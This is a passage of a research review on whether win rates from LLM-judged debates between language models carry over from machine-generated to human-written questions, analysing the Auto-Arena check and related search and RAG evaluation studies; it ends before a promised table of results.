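# LLM-judged debates: whether win rates carry over from synthetic to real questions

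## What a debate win rate measures and what it would mean for it to transfer

Evaluators compare large language models (LLMs) by the quality of their replies. A script can mark replies to questions that have one right answer, but advice, explanations and essays need a reader. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors see two models' replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Collecting enough votes on a newly released model can take a long time, so many evaluators use another language model as the reader. This *LLM judge* reads the replies of the models under test, the *candidates*, and gives a verdict. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) calls the practice a dominant paradigm for ranking language models.

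A judge can simply compare one answer from each candidate, but in a *judged debate* the candidates also respond to each other before the judge decides. Suppose an evaluator opens by asking whether a customer pays the original price after a shop cuts it by 20% and then raises the new price by 20%. This is the *seed question*. Candidate A answers that the final price is 4% lower. Candidate B, whose turn it is to attack, objects that A showed no working and asks what rise would have restored the original price. A says 25%, because going from 80 back to 100 takes a rise of 20, which is a quarter of 80. The candidates then swap roles for a second round, after which an LLM judge reads the whole exchange and names A the winner.

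The evaluator repeats this with 39 other seed questions. A wins 24 of the 40 debates, B wins 12, and the judge declares 4 ties. A's *win rate* is the share of debates it wins, but the figure depends on how ties are counted. It is 60% if only outright wins count, 65% if a tie counts as half a win, and 67% if the evaluator leaves ties out. Counting a tie as half a win matches the preference labels of 0, 0.5 and 1 that *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) takes from Chatbot Arena data.

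The choice of how to count draws can matter far more than it does in this example. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) had nine models debate in pairs on 25 topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. Each pair debated each topic twice, with the roles swapped, and a model won the topic only if the judge picked it both times. Against Llama-3-70b, GPT-4, which was also the judge, won 13 topics, drew 12 and lost none. Its win rate is 52% if draws count as losses, 76% if they count as half a win, and 100% if they are excluded, so two win rates are comparable only if they count draws the same way.

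A win rate also depends on the opponent, the debate format, the judge and the questions, and it does not measure how often the candidate is right. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, turned 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, into debates in which one model defends the official answer and the other defends an alternative of its own. Llama 3.1 8B got 50% of the questions right when answering alone and Mixtral 8×7B got 38%, but Mixtral won 395 debates out of 1,000 and Llama won 348. When Moniri and colleagues had their judge pick its main reason for each verdict, clarity and coherence were the most decisive. A debate win therefore depends on knowledge, skill in attack and presentation, as well as any errors the judge makes.

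Of all the parts of a debate setup, evaluators most readily let a machine generate the seed questions. When they do, the ranking is useful only if it would also hold on questions that people write or ask. *Transfer* means that a result on one question set agrees with the result on another. A *transfer check* is a study that runs the same candidates, debate format and judges on both sets and compares the results.

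### Three uses of debate

Language model researchers use "debate" for three procedures with different aims, and findings about one are weak evidence about the others.

In debate for ranking, models argue with each other so that an evaluator can learn which is better. The tournaments of Moniri and colleagues and of Cao and Zhao are of this kind, as is *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model also writes the seed questions. Whether win rates transfer matters for this use of debate because its result is the debaters' record of wins and losses.

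Debate can also be used to judge existing answers, with other models arguing about what the candidates wrote. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single judge with a group whose members have different role descriptions and speak in turn, seeing one another's comments. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) has advocates argue for each of two fixed answers, a judge score the arguments, and a jury of LLMs with assigned personas (a retired professor of ethics, a technology entrepreneur) vote. The measure of success is agreement with human verdicts. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, a single LLM judge agreed with people 72.5% of the time and the multi-round version of D3 agreed 86.3% of the time. This finding about judges might help someone who runs debates to rank models, and Auto-Arena's five judges do discuss a debate before they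 vote on it. But the finding doesn't show whether a candidate that wins on one set of questions would win on another.

Debate for oversight has a different purpose, which is to help a weak judge supervise models that know more than it does. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two models a story and had them argue for opposite answers to a question about it, before a judge who had not read the story. The measure of success was how often the judge chose the right answer, which was 76% of the time for LLM judges and 88% for human judges, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. Khan and colleagues also ranked the debaters by how often the judge picked the answer each was defending, averaging over both assignments of the answers because some answers are easier to defend than others. They used this ranking to test whether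 more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, which they did in this setting.

### Where the questions come from

A *synthetic question* is one written by a language model, called the *question generator*. A *human-written question* is one written by a person for a test, an exam or a benchmark (a fixed set of test items). A *user question* is one that somebody asked a system because they wanted the answer.

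Evaluators use "real" to describe both human-written questions and user questions, sometimes in the same paper. Auto-Arena prompts its question generator to write what a user would be likely to ask "in real life", but the "real-life" questions that Zhao and colleagues later compare with synthetic ones come from exams, a mathematics contest and an expert-written benchmark. Exam problems are usually complete and carefully worded, with a checked answer. Users' questions are often vague, leave out what the writer took for granted, or have no single answer. A result that transfers from synthetic questions to exam problems may therefore not transfer to users' questions.

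A pure sample of user questions is also harder to obtain. Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, consists of difficult prompts extracted automatically from Chatbot Arena conversations. People wrote these prompts, but some presumably did so to test the models, and the selection favours hard prompts over typical ones.

The source of the seed question determines only how a debate begins. When the format lets candidates question each other, as in the debate about the shop, everything after the opening is machine-written. This could make debates less sensitive to the question source than single answers are, because much of the exchange has the same origin in both conditions. It could also make them more sensitive, if a poor opening question leads the whole debate onto a tangent. The format alone doesn't establish either effect.

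Evaluators have three main reasons to generate questions despite all this. The most obvious is that it takes less human work. Cao and Zhao point out that two recent benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, needed nearly 1,000 experts from over 500 institutions and more than 60 mathematicians, respectively. Moniri and colleagues list the need for people to supply debate topics as a limitation of their method, even though they used only 25. With a generator, evaluators can cover a new subject or language by changing the prompt. Zhao and colleagues ran a tournament in Chinese after translating their prompts.

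Freshness is another. A fixed benchmark ages, while a generator can write a new set for every tournament.

Fresh questions are also less likely to have leaked into the candidates' training data, which may include the answers too. Zhao and colleagues could not see the training data, so they estimated leakage by searching the web for 100 questions from each of several sets. They counted a question as leaked if a stretch of 50 characters from it appeared in the top ten search snippets. By that test, 2% of their synthetic questions had leaked, against 42% for MMLU, 33% for ARC Challenge and 18% for HellaSwag, three older benchmarks. A looser test, which looked for sentences of similar meaning, gave 28% for the synthetic questions and 41%, 35% and 43% for the benchmarks. The synthetic questions had lower rates on both tests, but on the looser one their advantage over MMLU and ARC Challenge was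 much smaller. A generator learns to write questions from existing text, and many of the questions it writes resemble text already online.

Leakage may also distort debate results less than ordinary test scores. Cao and Zhao trained Llama 3.1 8B on their 50 test questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 50% to 82%. The trained model won only 46% of its debates against the untrained original on the same questions. This is one small model on 50 questions, but the result weakens the case against human-written seed questions, at least where the format makes a candidate defend its answer against criticism.

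### Three strengths of transfer

Somebody who claims that debate results on synthetic questions "hold" on human-written ones may mean any of three things.

The strongest claim is that win rates are equal on synthetic and real questions. Two finite sets of debates will almost never give identical figures, so this claim needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that the evaluator decides in advance to treat as unimportant. A weaker claim is that the models rank in the same order on both. What matters most to a buyer is whether both sets of results lead to the same decision about which model to use or reject.

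These come apart easily. Let a candidate win 80% of its debates against a rival on synthetic questions and 65% on human-written ones. The win rates differ by 15 points, yet the candidate is ahead on both sets and the order stands. Let another candidate win 52% and then 48%. The difference is only 4 points, inside a margin of, say, 5, and the order has reversed. (Chance alone can easily produce a reversal of that size.)

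Whether a drop in win rate changes a decision depends on the decision's threshold. Suppose a team will replace its present model only if the new one wins at least 60% of debates against it. A drop from 80% to 65% does not change the team's decision, and neither does a drop from 52% to 48%, since the team keeps the old model either way. A drop from 62% to 58% does change it, even though the new model still wins more often and the drop is within the 5-point margin. For a team that simply takes whichever model wins more often, only the drop from 52% to 48% changes the decision.

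In evaluations without debate, win rates also shift more between question sets than the ranking of models does. Lushtaku and colleagues compared eight small open models with the fixed opponents that several benchmarks prescribe. Qwen3.5-9B won 78% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and 50% on the newer version of Arena-Hard; Olmo-3-7B-Think won 54% and 15%. The top four models ranked in the same order on all four English question sets. Lower down, the order varied. Apertus-8B led EuroLLM-9B by six points on the older Arena-Hard and trailed it by one on MT-Bench. The opponents changed along with the questions, so the questions alone may not explain the drop in win rates.

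### From win rates to strengths

A win rate describes a candidate against a particular opponent, and in a tournament the candidates may not all meet. Evaluators therefore often fit a *Bradley-Terry score*, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published the method in 1952. Each candidate receives one number, its strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts who beats whom. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, the probability *p* that A wins is

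p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The fitting procedure looks for the strengths under which the observed wins and losses are most probable. Only differences count, so the evaluator has to fix one candidate's strength at an arbitrary value. Turning the formula round gives a − b = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of winning. Multiplication by 400 / ln 10, as Lushtaku and colleagues do it, puts the result on the Elo scale familiar from chess:

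Elo difference = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

| Win rate | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 54% | 28 |
| 65% | 108 |
| 75.86% | 199 |
| 80% | 241 |
| 90% | 382 |
| 95% | 512 |

The same change in win rate can represent different changes in strength, depending on where it starts. A rise from 50% to 54% is worth about 28 Elo points, but the similar-sized gap between 75.86% and 80%, GPT-4's two win rates in the Auto-Arena check, is worth about 42. A larger drop in strength also doesn't necessarily change the order. The 80% candidate loses 133 points in falling to 65% without changing the order, whereas the 52% candidate's fall to 48% reverses it with a loss of only 28 points.

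The Bradley-Terry model assumes that strengths add up, so if A beats B in 80% of debates and B beats C in 80%, it predicts that A beats C in about 94%. Real candidates may not fit this pattern, and A might even lose to C. Cao and Zhao found only one marginal case of such a cycle among the 55 pairings of their eleven models, which supports the order but does not show that the predicted percentages are right. They also found that the scores depend on which models take part. Adding one model moved DeepSeek V3's Bradley-Terry score from 1963 to 1981, although DeepSeek V3 itself had not changed. If a transfer check fits scores to different groups of candidates on its two question sets, a shift like this could look like an effect of the questions.

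Ties affect the Elo lead even more than they affect the win rate. GPT-4's 13 wins and 12 draws against Llama-3-70b give it a lead of 14 Elo points if draws count as losses and 200 if they count as half a win. If the evaluator drops the draws, GPT-4 has won every remaining debate, so its odds of winning are infinite and those debates alone yield no finite lead.

The same unevenness affects an equivalence margin set in percentage points. If an evaluator ignores differences of up to 5 percentage points, a rise from 50% to 55% between well-matched candidates is ignored, which is a change of about 35 Elo points. When one candidate already wins 90% of the debates, a rise to 95% is also ignored, although it is a change of about 130 Elo points.

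## The Auto-Arena check on synthetic and human-written mathematics questions

Only one study appears to have checked whether win rates in debates carry over from synthetic to real questions. Zhao and colleagues included the check in an appendix to their 2025 ACL paper on Auto-Arena to defend their use of synthetic questions. They had GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku debate 30 synthetic and 30 human-written mathematics questions. GPT-4-Turbo won 80.00% of the debates on the synthetic questions and 75.86% on the human-written ones, results that Zhao and colleagues call consistent. The two figures are close, but each is based on only about 30 debates between a strong model and a much weaker one.

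### How Auto-Arena runs a debate

An Auto-Arena tournament begins with the question generator, which writes questions in the eight categories of MT-Bench: writing, roleplay, extraction (finding information in a passage), reasoning, mathematics, coding, STEM knowledge, and humanities and social science. Zhao and colleagues give the generator the same prompt for each category, with a different instruction and example question. The prompt calls for varied, "complicated and difficult" questions that users would be likely to ask and that a chatbot can answer without further input. The example question for mathematics is to find the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The mathematics questions the generator wrote included one about the differential equation dy/dx + 2y = e^(−2x) with y(0) = 1, and one about the integral of (x² + 2x + 2)/(x³ + 3x² + 3x + 1).

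The generator may later compete as a candidate, so it could gain an advantage by writing questions that suit it. To guard against this, Zhao and colleagues did not tell the generator that it would compete and, unlike an earlier evaluation, did not restrict it to questions it was confident of answering.

Two candidates then debate each question over three rounds, in a format modelled on Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one style of competitive debate. A candidate can *respond* to a question, *criticize* the opponent's answers, or *raise* a follow-up question that targets the opponent's weaknesses. It can also *think* in a note that the opponent does not see. Candidate A, chosen at random, speaks first.

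| Round | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A answers the seed question | B criticizes the answer and raises a question | A answers B's question |
| 2 | B answers the seed question | A criticizes the answer and raises a question | B answers A's question |
| 3 | A criticizes B's earlier answers and raises a question | B answers, criticizes A and raises a question | A answers B's question |

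Over the debate, each candidate gives three answers, makes two criticisms and asks two questions. Only two of the six answers address the seed question, and the other four address questions that the candidates wrote. In mathematics, Zhao and colleagues cut off each answer at 300 words, and each criticism and its follow-up question at a combined 300 words, because LLM judges tend to prefer long replies.

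The judges are the five models that currently rank highest in the tournament, excluding the candidates and all models from their families. GPT-4, for example, cannot judge a debate that involves GPT-3.5. MMLU scores determine the ranking for the first pairings. Each judge reads the whole debate and votes for A, B or a tie. It then reads the other judges' verdicts and votes again, and the majority of the second votes decides the result. For questions in mathematics, reasoning and coding, the best judge also writes a reference answer that the judges use to check the candidates' answers.

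In the main tournament, discussion between the judges raised the share of debates on which two randomly picked judges agreed from 53% to 64%. A majority verdict from five judges varies less than one judge's verdict, but it is still uncertain for any single debate.

### The two sets of questions

For the check, Zhao and colleagues used the April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo, then the strongest GPT-4 model, and Claude 3 Haiku, the cheapest Claude 3 model. Both date from the first half of 2024, so the check tested models that are now more than two years old.

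The human-written set contained ten expert-drafted questions from MT-Bench, four from the 2024 AMC-8, a contest for American middle-school pupils, and 16 college entrance exam questions from AGI-Eval. MT-Bench has ten questions in each category, so these must be all of its mathematics questions. One of them is the triangle problem that the generator's prompt gives as an example, which may have made the synthetic and human-written sets more alike than two independent sets would be.

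The two sets may have differed in more than their source. Both generated mathematics questions that Zhao and colleagues print are calculus exercises, and a middle-school contest contains no calculus. If the rest of the synthetic set resembles those two questions, the sets also differed in topic and difficulty. The human-written questions were probably also more likely to appear in the candidates' training data, because MT-Bench had been public since 2023. Any of these differences could raise or lower GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, and two of them could cancel out.

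The appendix does not name the generator of the synthetic set, but it was probably GPT-4-Turbo, one of the two debaters. In *Auto Arena of LLMs*, an earlier version of the paper, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say that GPT-4 generated the tournament's questions. In a blog post with the same title, Zhao and colleagues name the generator as GPT-4-0409, the version of GPT-4-Turbo used in the check. If GPT-4-Turbo did write the synthetic questions, switching to human-written ones also removed any advantage it had from debating its own questions.

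### Changing the generator instead of the source

A second experiment in the same paper gives some idea of how large such an advantage might be. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku each wrote 30 mathematics questions and then debated both sets. GPT-4-Turbo won 80.00% of the debates on its own questions and 76.92% on Haiku's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that if the generator favours itself, the effect is too small to change which model comes first. That conclusion is fair for this pair, since Haiku lost clearly even on its own questions.

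Changing the generator moved the win rate by 3.1 points, and switching from synthetic to human-written questions moved it by 4.1. GPT-4-Turbo's win rates on Haiku's questions and on the human-written questions differ by only 1.1 points. These differences may all be due to chance. The choice of generator may also matter about as much as the choice between a generator and a human author, in which case a result on one model's questions might not hold on another's. The experiments are too small to tell these explanations apart.

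The two comparisons may also not be fully independent. The win rate on GPT-4's questions in the second experiment is identical to the win rate on synthetic questions in the first, and both sets contained 30 mathematics questions. Zhao and colleagues may have reported the same debates in both experiments. If so, the comparisons share a baseline, and an unusually good run for GPT-4-Turbo on that set would inflate both differences.

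### The counts behind the percentages

Zhao and colleagues report percentages but not the numbers of wins, which have to be inferred. With 30 questions or fewer, 75.86% can only be 22 wins out of 29. A rate of 76.92% fits 20 out of 26 (or 10 out of 13, which would mean that more than half the debates were missing), and 80.00% fits 24 out of 30. These inferred counts suggest that one debate is missing from the human-written set and four from the set Haiku wrote.

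The missing debates may have been ties. The judges are free to declare a tie, yet the two candidates' win rates add up to 100% on every set. Five judges can also split two, two and one, which leaves no majority. Or some questions may have turned out to be unusable. Depending on the explanation, an evaluator might leave the missing debates out, count each as half a win, or count only outright wins over all 30 questions:

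| Questions | Inferred wins | Missing debates left out | Missing debates as half a win | Outright wins out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, probably by GPT-4-Turbo | 24 of 30 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Human-written | 22 of 29 | 75.9% | 75.0% | 73.3% |
| Synthetic, by Claude 3 Haiku | 20 of 26 | 76.9% | 73.3% | 66.7% |

The synthetic and human-written sets differ by 4.1, 5.0 or 6.7 points, depending on the rule. The difference between the two generators varies much more, from 3.1 to 13.3 points.

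Even the direction of the main result is not quite certain. The 80.00% figure could also mean 20 wins out of 25, with five debates missing. In that case, if only outright wins counted, GPT-4-Turbo would have done better on the human-written questions (73.3%) than on the synthetic ones (66.7%). The simpler count of 24 out of 30 is more likely, but a published table of wins, losses and ties would have shown which is correct.

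If the judges had given GPT-4-Turbo one more of the 29 debates on human-written questions, its win rate there would have been 79.3%, less than a point below the synthetic figure. With so few debates, chance could easily produce the reported gap of 4.1 points, and it could just as easily hide a larger one. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the win rates "should be similar" if the results generalized, but they didn't set an equivalence margin, so the word "consistent" has no exact meaning here. A difference of 4.1 points falls within a margin of 5 points but outside a margin of 3.

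### Could people tell the questions apart?

As further support, Zhao and colleagues showed the same 60 questions in random order to two volunteers who frequently use language models. The volunteers could label each question as written by a model or as a real-life question, or say they could not tell.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 1 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 45.8% |
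| Volunteer 2 | 38.9% | 11.9% | 49.2% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that people most likely cannot tell the sources apart, citing the low share of correct answers and the lack of agreement between the volunteers. The volunteers' Cohen's kappa was −0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The second volunteer's answers do not fit this conclusion well. The percentages match 59 ratings per volunteer (38.9% is 23 out of 59, rounded down). On that reading, volunteer 2 chose a source 30 times and was right 23 times (77%), which would happen only about 0.3% of the time by random guessing. Volunteer 1 chose a source 32 times and was right 16 times, exactly what guessing would give. So one volunteer apparently recognized many of the questions and the other recognized none, but two people are too few to show which is typical.

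The negative kappa does not support the conclusion either, because kappa measures only whether the volunteers agree with each other. If one person identified every question correctly and another guessed, their kappa would be around zero even though the sources were distinguishable. The share of correct answers is also low partly because the volunteers had a third option, which was to decline to choose. Volunteer 2 was correct on only 39% of all the questions because they declined on half of them.

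(The missing rating may be related to the missing debate. If one human-written question dropped out of the study, that would leave 59 questions to rate and 29 human-written questions to debate, which matches both sets of percentages. This is a guess, but it would explain the human-written set without any ties.)

Even if readers could not tell synthetic questions from human-written ones at all, that would not show that win rates carry over. Readers recognize a question by its wording, whereas a win rate depends on whether the question brings out a difference between the models. Two problems can have the same style and length even though one is routine for both models and the other is too hard for the weaker one. Conversely, a leftover exam instruction may reveal that a person wrote the question without affecting which model wins the debate.

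Reading questions one at a time also hides properties of the whole set. Suppose a generator writes 30 calculus exercises, each of which could have come from a textbook. The set still leaves out geometry, probability and arithmetic, so a candidate that is unusually good at calculus will do better on it than on a real exam.

### The argument from follow-up questions

Zhao and colleagues' better argument is that follow-up questions make the seed question matter less. A model can answer the seed question well and still lose the debate, and in the check the same two models wrote the follow-up questions for both the synthetic and the human-written sets.

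Auto-Arena includes an example with the same two models as the check. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku both opened with correct answers to a question about an infinite series, and the judges called a tie based on those answers alone. After the later rounds of follow-up questions, the judges preferred GPT-4-Turbo, which had explained the theory behind its answer more fully.

But the follow-up questions depend on the seed question. The prompt instructs candidates to ask about variations on the opponent's previous answer or the reasons for it, so the debate tends to stay on the same kind of problem. In another example, the seed question is how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "LETTER". Yi-34B, an open model, gets the answer wrong by miscounting the repeated letters and miscalculating the factorials. Claude 3 Haiku points out the errors and asks about "BANANA", and Yi-34B again gets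 the factorials wrong. If the seed question had been about geometry, Haiku would have had no reason to ask about repeated letters, and Yi-34B's weakness might not have been exposed.

A direct test of the argument would have the judges rule twice on each question, once on the opening answers alone and once on the full debate. If follow-up questions make a question's source matter less, the difference in results between synthetic and human-written questions should be smaller for full debates than for opening answers. Zhao and colleagues ran a version of their tournament without the debates, but only on synthetic questions, so the argument is plausible but untested.

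If this explanation is correct, it also implies a drawback. A win rate that depends less on the seed question also depends less on how well the candidates answer it. Someone choosing a chatbot mostly cares about those first answers, because most users will never ask two models to criticize each other's work.

### Beyond one pair and one subject

The check was a weak test of whether the order of models carries over to human-written questions, because it compared two models that were far apart. The order would have changed only if GPT-4-Turbo had lost its lead of about 240 Elo points on those questions. A drop of four percentage points in win rate could have reversed the order of a closely matched pair, but the check didn't include one.

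Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for this kind of test, because most of the questions have a definite answer and the judges can compare the candidates' work with a reference answer. In writing or roleplay the judges have no reference answer, and they may reward different qualities when a vague human request replaces a tidy generated one. Zhao and colleagues did not compare question sources in any of the other seven categories.

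The check also did not cover questions from users, since all of the human-written ones came from tests. Zhao and colleagues make a broader comparison between their tournament ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where users write the prompts, but the two differ in format and judges as well as in questions.

Zhao and colleagues list the mix of question categories as a limitation of Auto-Arena, because they designed it themselves and it may differ from the mix in real use. A different mix can change a model's overall win rate even if its win rate within each category carries over perfectly. Suppose a candidate wins 80% of its debates in mathematics and 50% in writing, on both synthetic and user questions. With equal numbers of each, its overall win rate is 65%. If only one user question in ten is about mathematics and the rest are about writing, its win rate on user questions is 53%. Performance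 did vary by category in the Auto-Arena tournament. Qwen1.5-72B did relatively well in mathematics and worse in coding, while DeepSeek-LLM-67B was about average in most categories and weak in writing.

Nobody appears to have repeated the check since, with newer models or in another subject, and no debate benchmark seems to publish its results by question source. Evaluators still rank models by debate. For instance, Hugging Face's *Letting Large Models Debate* (2024) introduced a multilingual Debate Arena that the Beijing research institute BAAI opened that year. But evaluators usually draw all their questions from a single source, as Cao and Zhao did with MMLU-Pro, so they cannot tell whether the results would hold on questions from another source.

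Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to a larger check. Zhao and colleagues estimate that one debate, including the five judges, costs $0.22 if every model is priced like GPT-4o. At that rate, their 60 debates would have cost about $13, and 500 debates on each set would have cost about $220.

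## What happened to rankings when synthetic questions replaced human ones in other evaluations

Several research teams have ranked the same search systems, or the same language models answering alone, on both synthetic and human questions. In some of these studies the order hardly changed, but in one, the model that did best on the human-written version of a test came last on the synthetic version. None of these studies involved debate, so they are only indirect evidence about debate win rates. But a flaw in synthetic questions that distorts these rankings could also distort rankings from debates.

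*Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) simulates the searches of people who can't recall the name of something. It explains the reasoning behind most comparisons of synthetic and human queries, which is that if synthetic queries are a good substitute for users' queries, they should rank search systems in a similar order. Researchers usually measure that similarity with Kendall's tau.

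### Kendall's tau

Tau compares two rankings one pair of systems at a time. A pair is *concordant* if both rankings put the same system ahead and *discordant* if they disagree. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and n systems,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 when agreements and disagreements are equally common. Five models form ten pairs, so if two neighbours swap places, nine pairs agree, one disagrees, and tau is 0.8. When there are no ties, the share of pairs that the rankings order differently is (1 − tau)/2.

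A tied pair counts as neither concordant nor discordant, which moves tau closer to zero. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) therefore recommends a variant, tau-b, for rankings with ties. Tau-b replaces the denominator with √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂)), where n₀ is the number of pairs and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings.

Two samples of human-written questions would also produce somewhat different rankings, so a tau below 1 does not prove that synthetic questions caused the disagreement. *BenchBrowser* (2026) estimates this baseline disagreement by drawing random subsamples from a trusted test and comparing their rankings with the ranking on the whole test. The average tau is a ceiling for any other question set of that size. Rankings also shifted without synthetic questions in *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025), where tau was only 0.500 between two snapshots of one scientific search collection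 taken at different times. Most of the studies below lack a baseline like the one in *BenchBrowser*, so some of the disagreement they report may be sampling error.

### Search systems

In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) ranked 31 search systems that research groups had entered in a 2023 evaluation campaign, which involved no debate. Each system returned a list of passages for each query, and human assessors graded the passages for relevance on a four-level scale. The campaign used 51 real queries and 31 synthetic ones, of which GPT-4 wrote 18 and T5, a much smaller language model, wrote 13. For each synthetic one, the model read a randomly chosen passage and wrote a query that the passage would answer.

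The two rankings agreed fairly closely, with a tau of 0.8151, meaning that 43 of the 465 pairs of systems were in the opposite order. But before the comparison, the assessors had kept only 31 of the 97 generated queries, rejecting those that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages. An evaluator who uses generated queries without such a filter can't assume the same result.

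Changing how the systems were scored reduced agreement between the rankings far more than changing the source of the queries. Rahmani and colleagues rescored the synthetic queries with what they call sparse judgments, which treat the passage used to generate each query as the only relevant one. Kendall's tau fell to 0.157, with 196 of the 465 pairs of systems in reversed order. The assessors had found more than 70 at least partly relevant passages per synthetic query, so a system could return many useful passages and get no credit.

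When GPT-4 graded the passages instead, tau was 0.8568, slightly higher than with human grades. Yet GPT-4 and the assessors agreed only modestly on individual passages from the synthetic queries (Cohen's kappa was 0.26). An LLM judge can therefore make many errors on single items and still produce a similar ranking, provided the errors don't systematically favour some of the systems. (A nearly identical tau of 0.8571, which Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SynDL*, report for 37 systems, tests GPT-4's grades against human grades. It is not evidence about the source of the queries.)

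Systems of every type scored higher on the synthetic queries than on the real ones. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same data in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* to see which systems benefited. They used regression on the scores, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. With human grading, a query written by GPT-4 raised a system's score by 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grading by GPT-4 raised it by 0.207.

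The later paper also reports that systems built on GPT models do better on GPT-4's queries or with GPT-4's grades, whereas the earlier one found little or no such bias. The regression found a small bias towards GPT-based systems in GPT-4's grades, on one of two measures. The evidence of bias in the queries is weaker, because the regression did not test for it and the claim is based on plots of results from 18 queries. The later paper concludes that these biases matter more for a system's absolute score than for comparisons between systems.

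### A search system for students

Real users' queries can differ more from generated ones. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested the search component of a chatbot for students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and collected 322 queries from 89 students through a survey about what they had recently needed to know.

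The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' queries. A typical synthetic question asks what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Session end date?" or "Timetable?". The synthetic questions drew on 165 pages and documents, compared with 53 for the students' queries, and the academic calendar alone answered a quarter of the student queries that Kucia and Gawlik could score.

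There was again no debate, and an answer key took the place of a judge. The score was the share of queries for which the search returned the correct source among its first five results. Two of the three setups match queries to documents by meaning alone, and the hybrid also matches keywords:

| Search setup | Synthetic | Students' | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, meaning only | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
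| Qdrant, meaning only | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, hybrid | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

The hybrid was clearly best on the synthetic questions. Kucia and Gawlik say that the ranking inverts on the students' queries, but the scores of 0.545 and 0.527 correspond to 90 and 87 correct results out of 165, and a difference of three queries is too small to show that the hybrid is worse. Still, a team choosing on the synthetic scores would have accepted the slowest setup for an advantage that did not appear on the students' queries. In terms of the three strengths of transfer, the decision failed to transfer, even though the evidence for a change of order is weak.

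The smaller number of student queries does not explain the drop in scores. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions, and the hybrid scored at least 0.824 on every one. But there are other reasons to be cautious about the student scores. A rule that ignores the query and always returns the five most requested pages would score 0.545, as high as the best search setup. Only 165 of the 322 queries could be scored, because the rest needed live or personal information or were too vague to match to one document. Kucia and Gawlik also suspect that people write more tersely in a survey than they would to a chatbot.

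### Language models that answer from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a set of documents and a language model writes an answer from what the search found. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) varied each of these parts, using four sets of documents with about 100 human and 100 synthetic questions each. In two of the sets, the human questions were ones that employees of the software company Pega had asked chatbots, though an expert had filtered at least one set. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions.

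Van Elburg and colleagues scored the systems' answers, without any debate, partly by similarity to a reference answer and partly with an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini.

The rankings on human and synthetic questions mostly agreed when only the search settings varied. Average tau was 0.84 on one measure of word overlap with the reference answer and 0.67 on two other similarity measures. The rankings differed substantially when the search stayed fixed and the answering model varied among GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. In that case, tau was negative on some combinations of dataset and measure. The second comparison is more relevant to debates, which also rank language models.

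Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific, which left less room for answers to differ. This would affect comparisons between models with different writing styles more than comparisons between search settings that feed the same model. The researchers also suspect a bias towards GPT-4o, which both generated the synthetic questions and was one of the models being ranked. The reference answers can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use them.

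But the contrast may be partly because the ranking of search settings was easier to reproduce. There were only four settings, and more retrieved text usually led to better scores, so almost any sensible set of questions would give a similar order. The five models had no such obvious order. They also make only ten pairs, so one reversed pair lowers tau by 0.2, and van Elburg and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because they had so few systems. Their results are good evidence that a ranking of search settings can carry over when a ranking of models does not, but they give little indication of how often that happens.

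### Question sets written from documents

In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) compared many more question generators. They had 13 language models each write new questions about passages from 12 datasets that already had human-written questions. They then ranked language models (apparently the same 13, judging by the published coefficients) on the human-written and synthetic questions. The models answered without seeing the passages and without any debate. The researchers scored multiple-choice questions with an answer key and had an LLM judge compare open-ended answers with a reference answer.

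They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1 but is not interchangeable with tau. A selection of their results shows how much depended on the generator:

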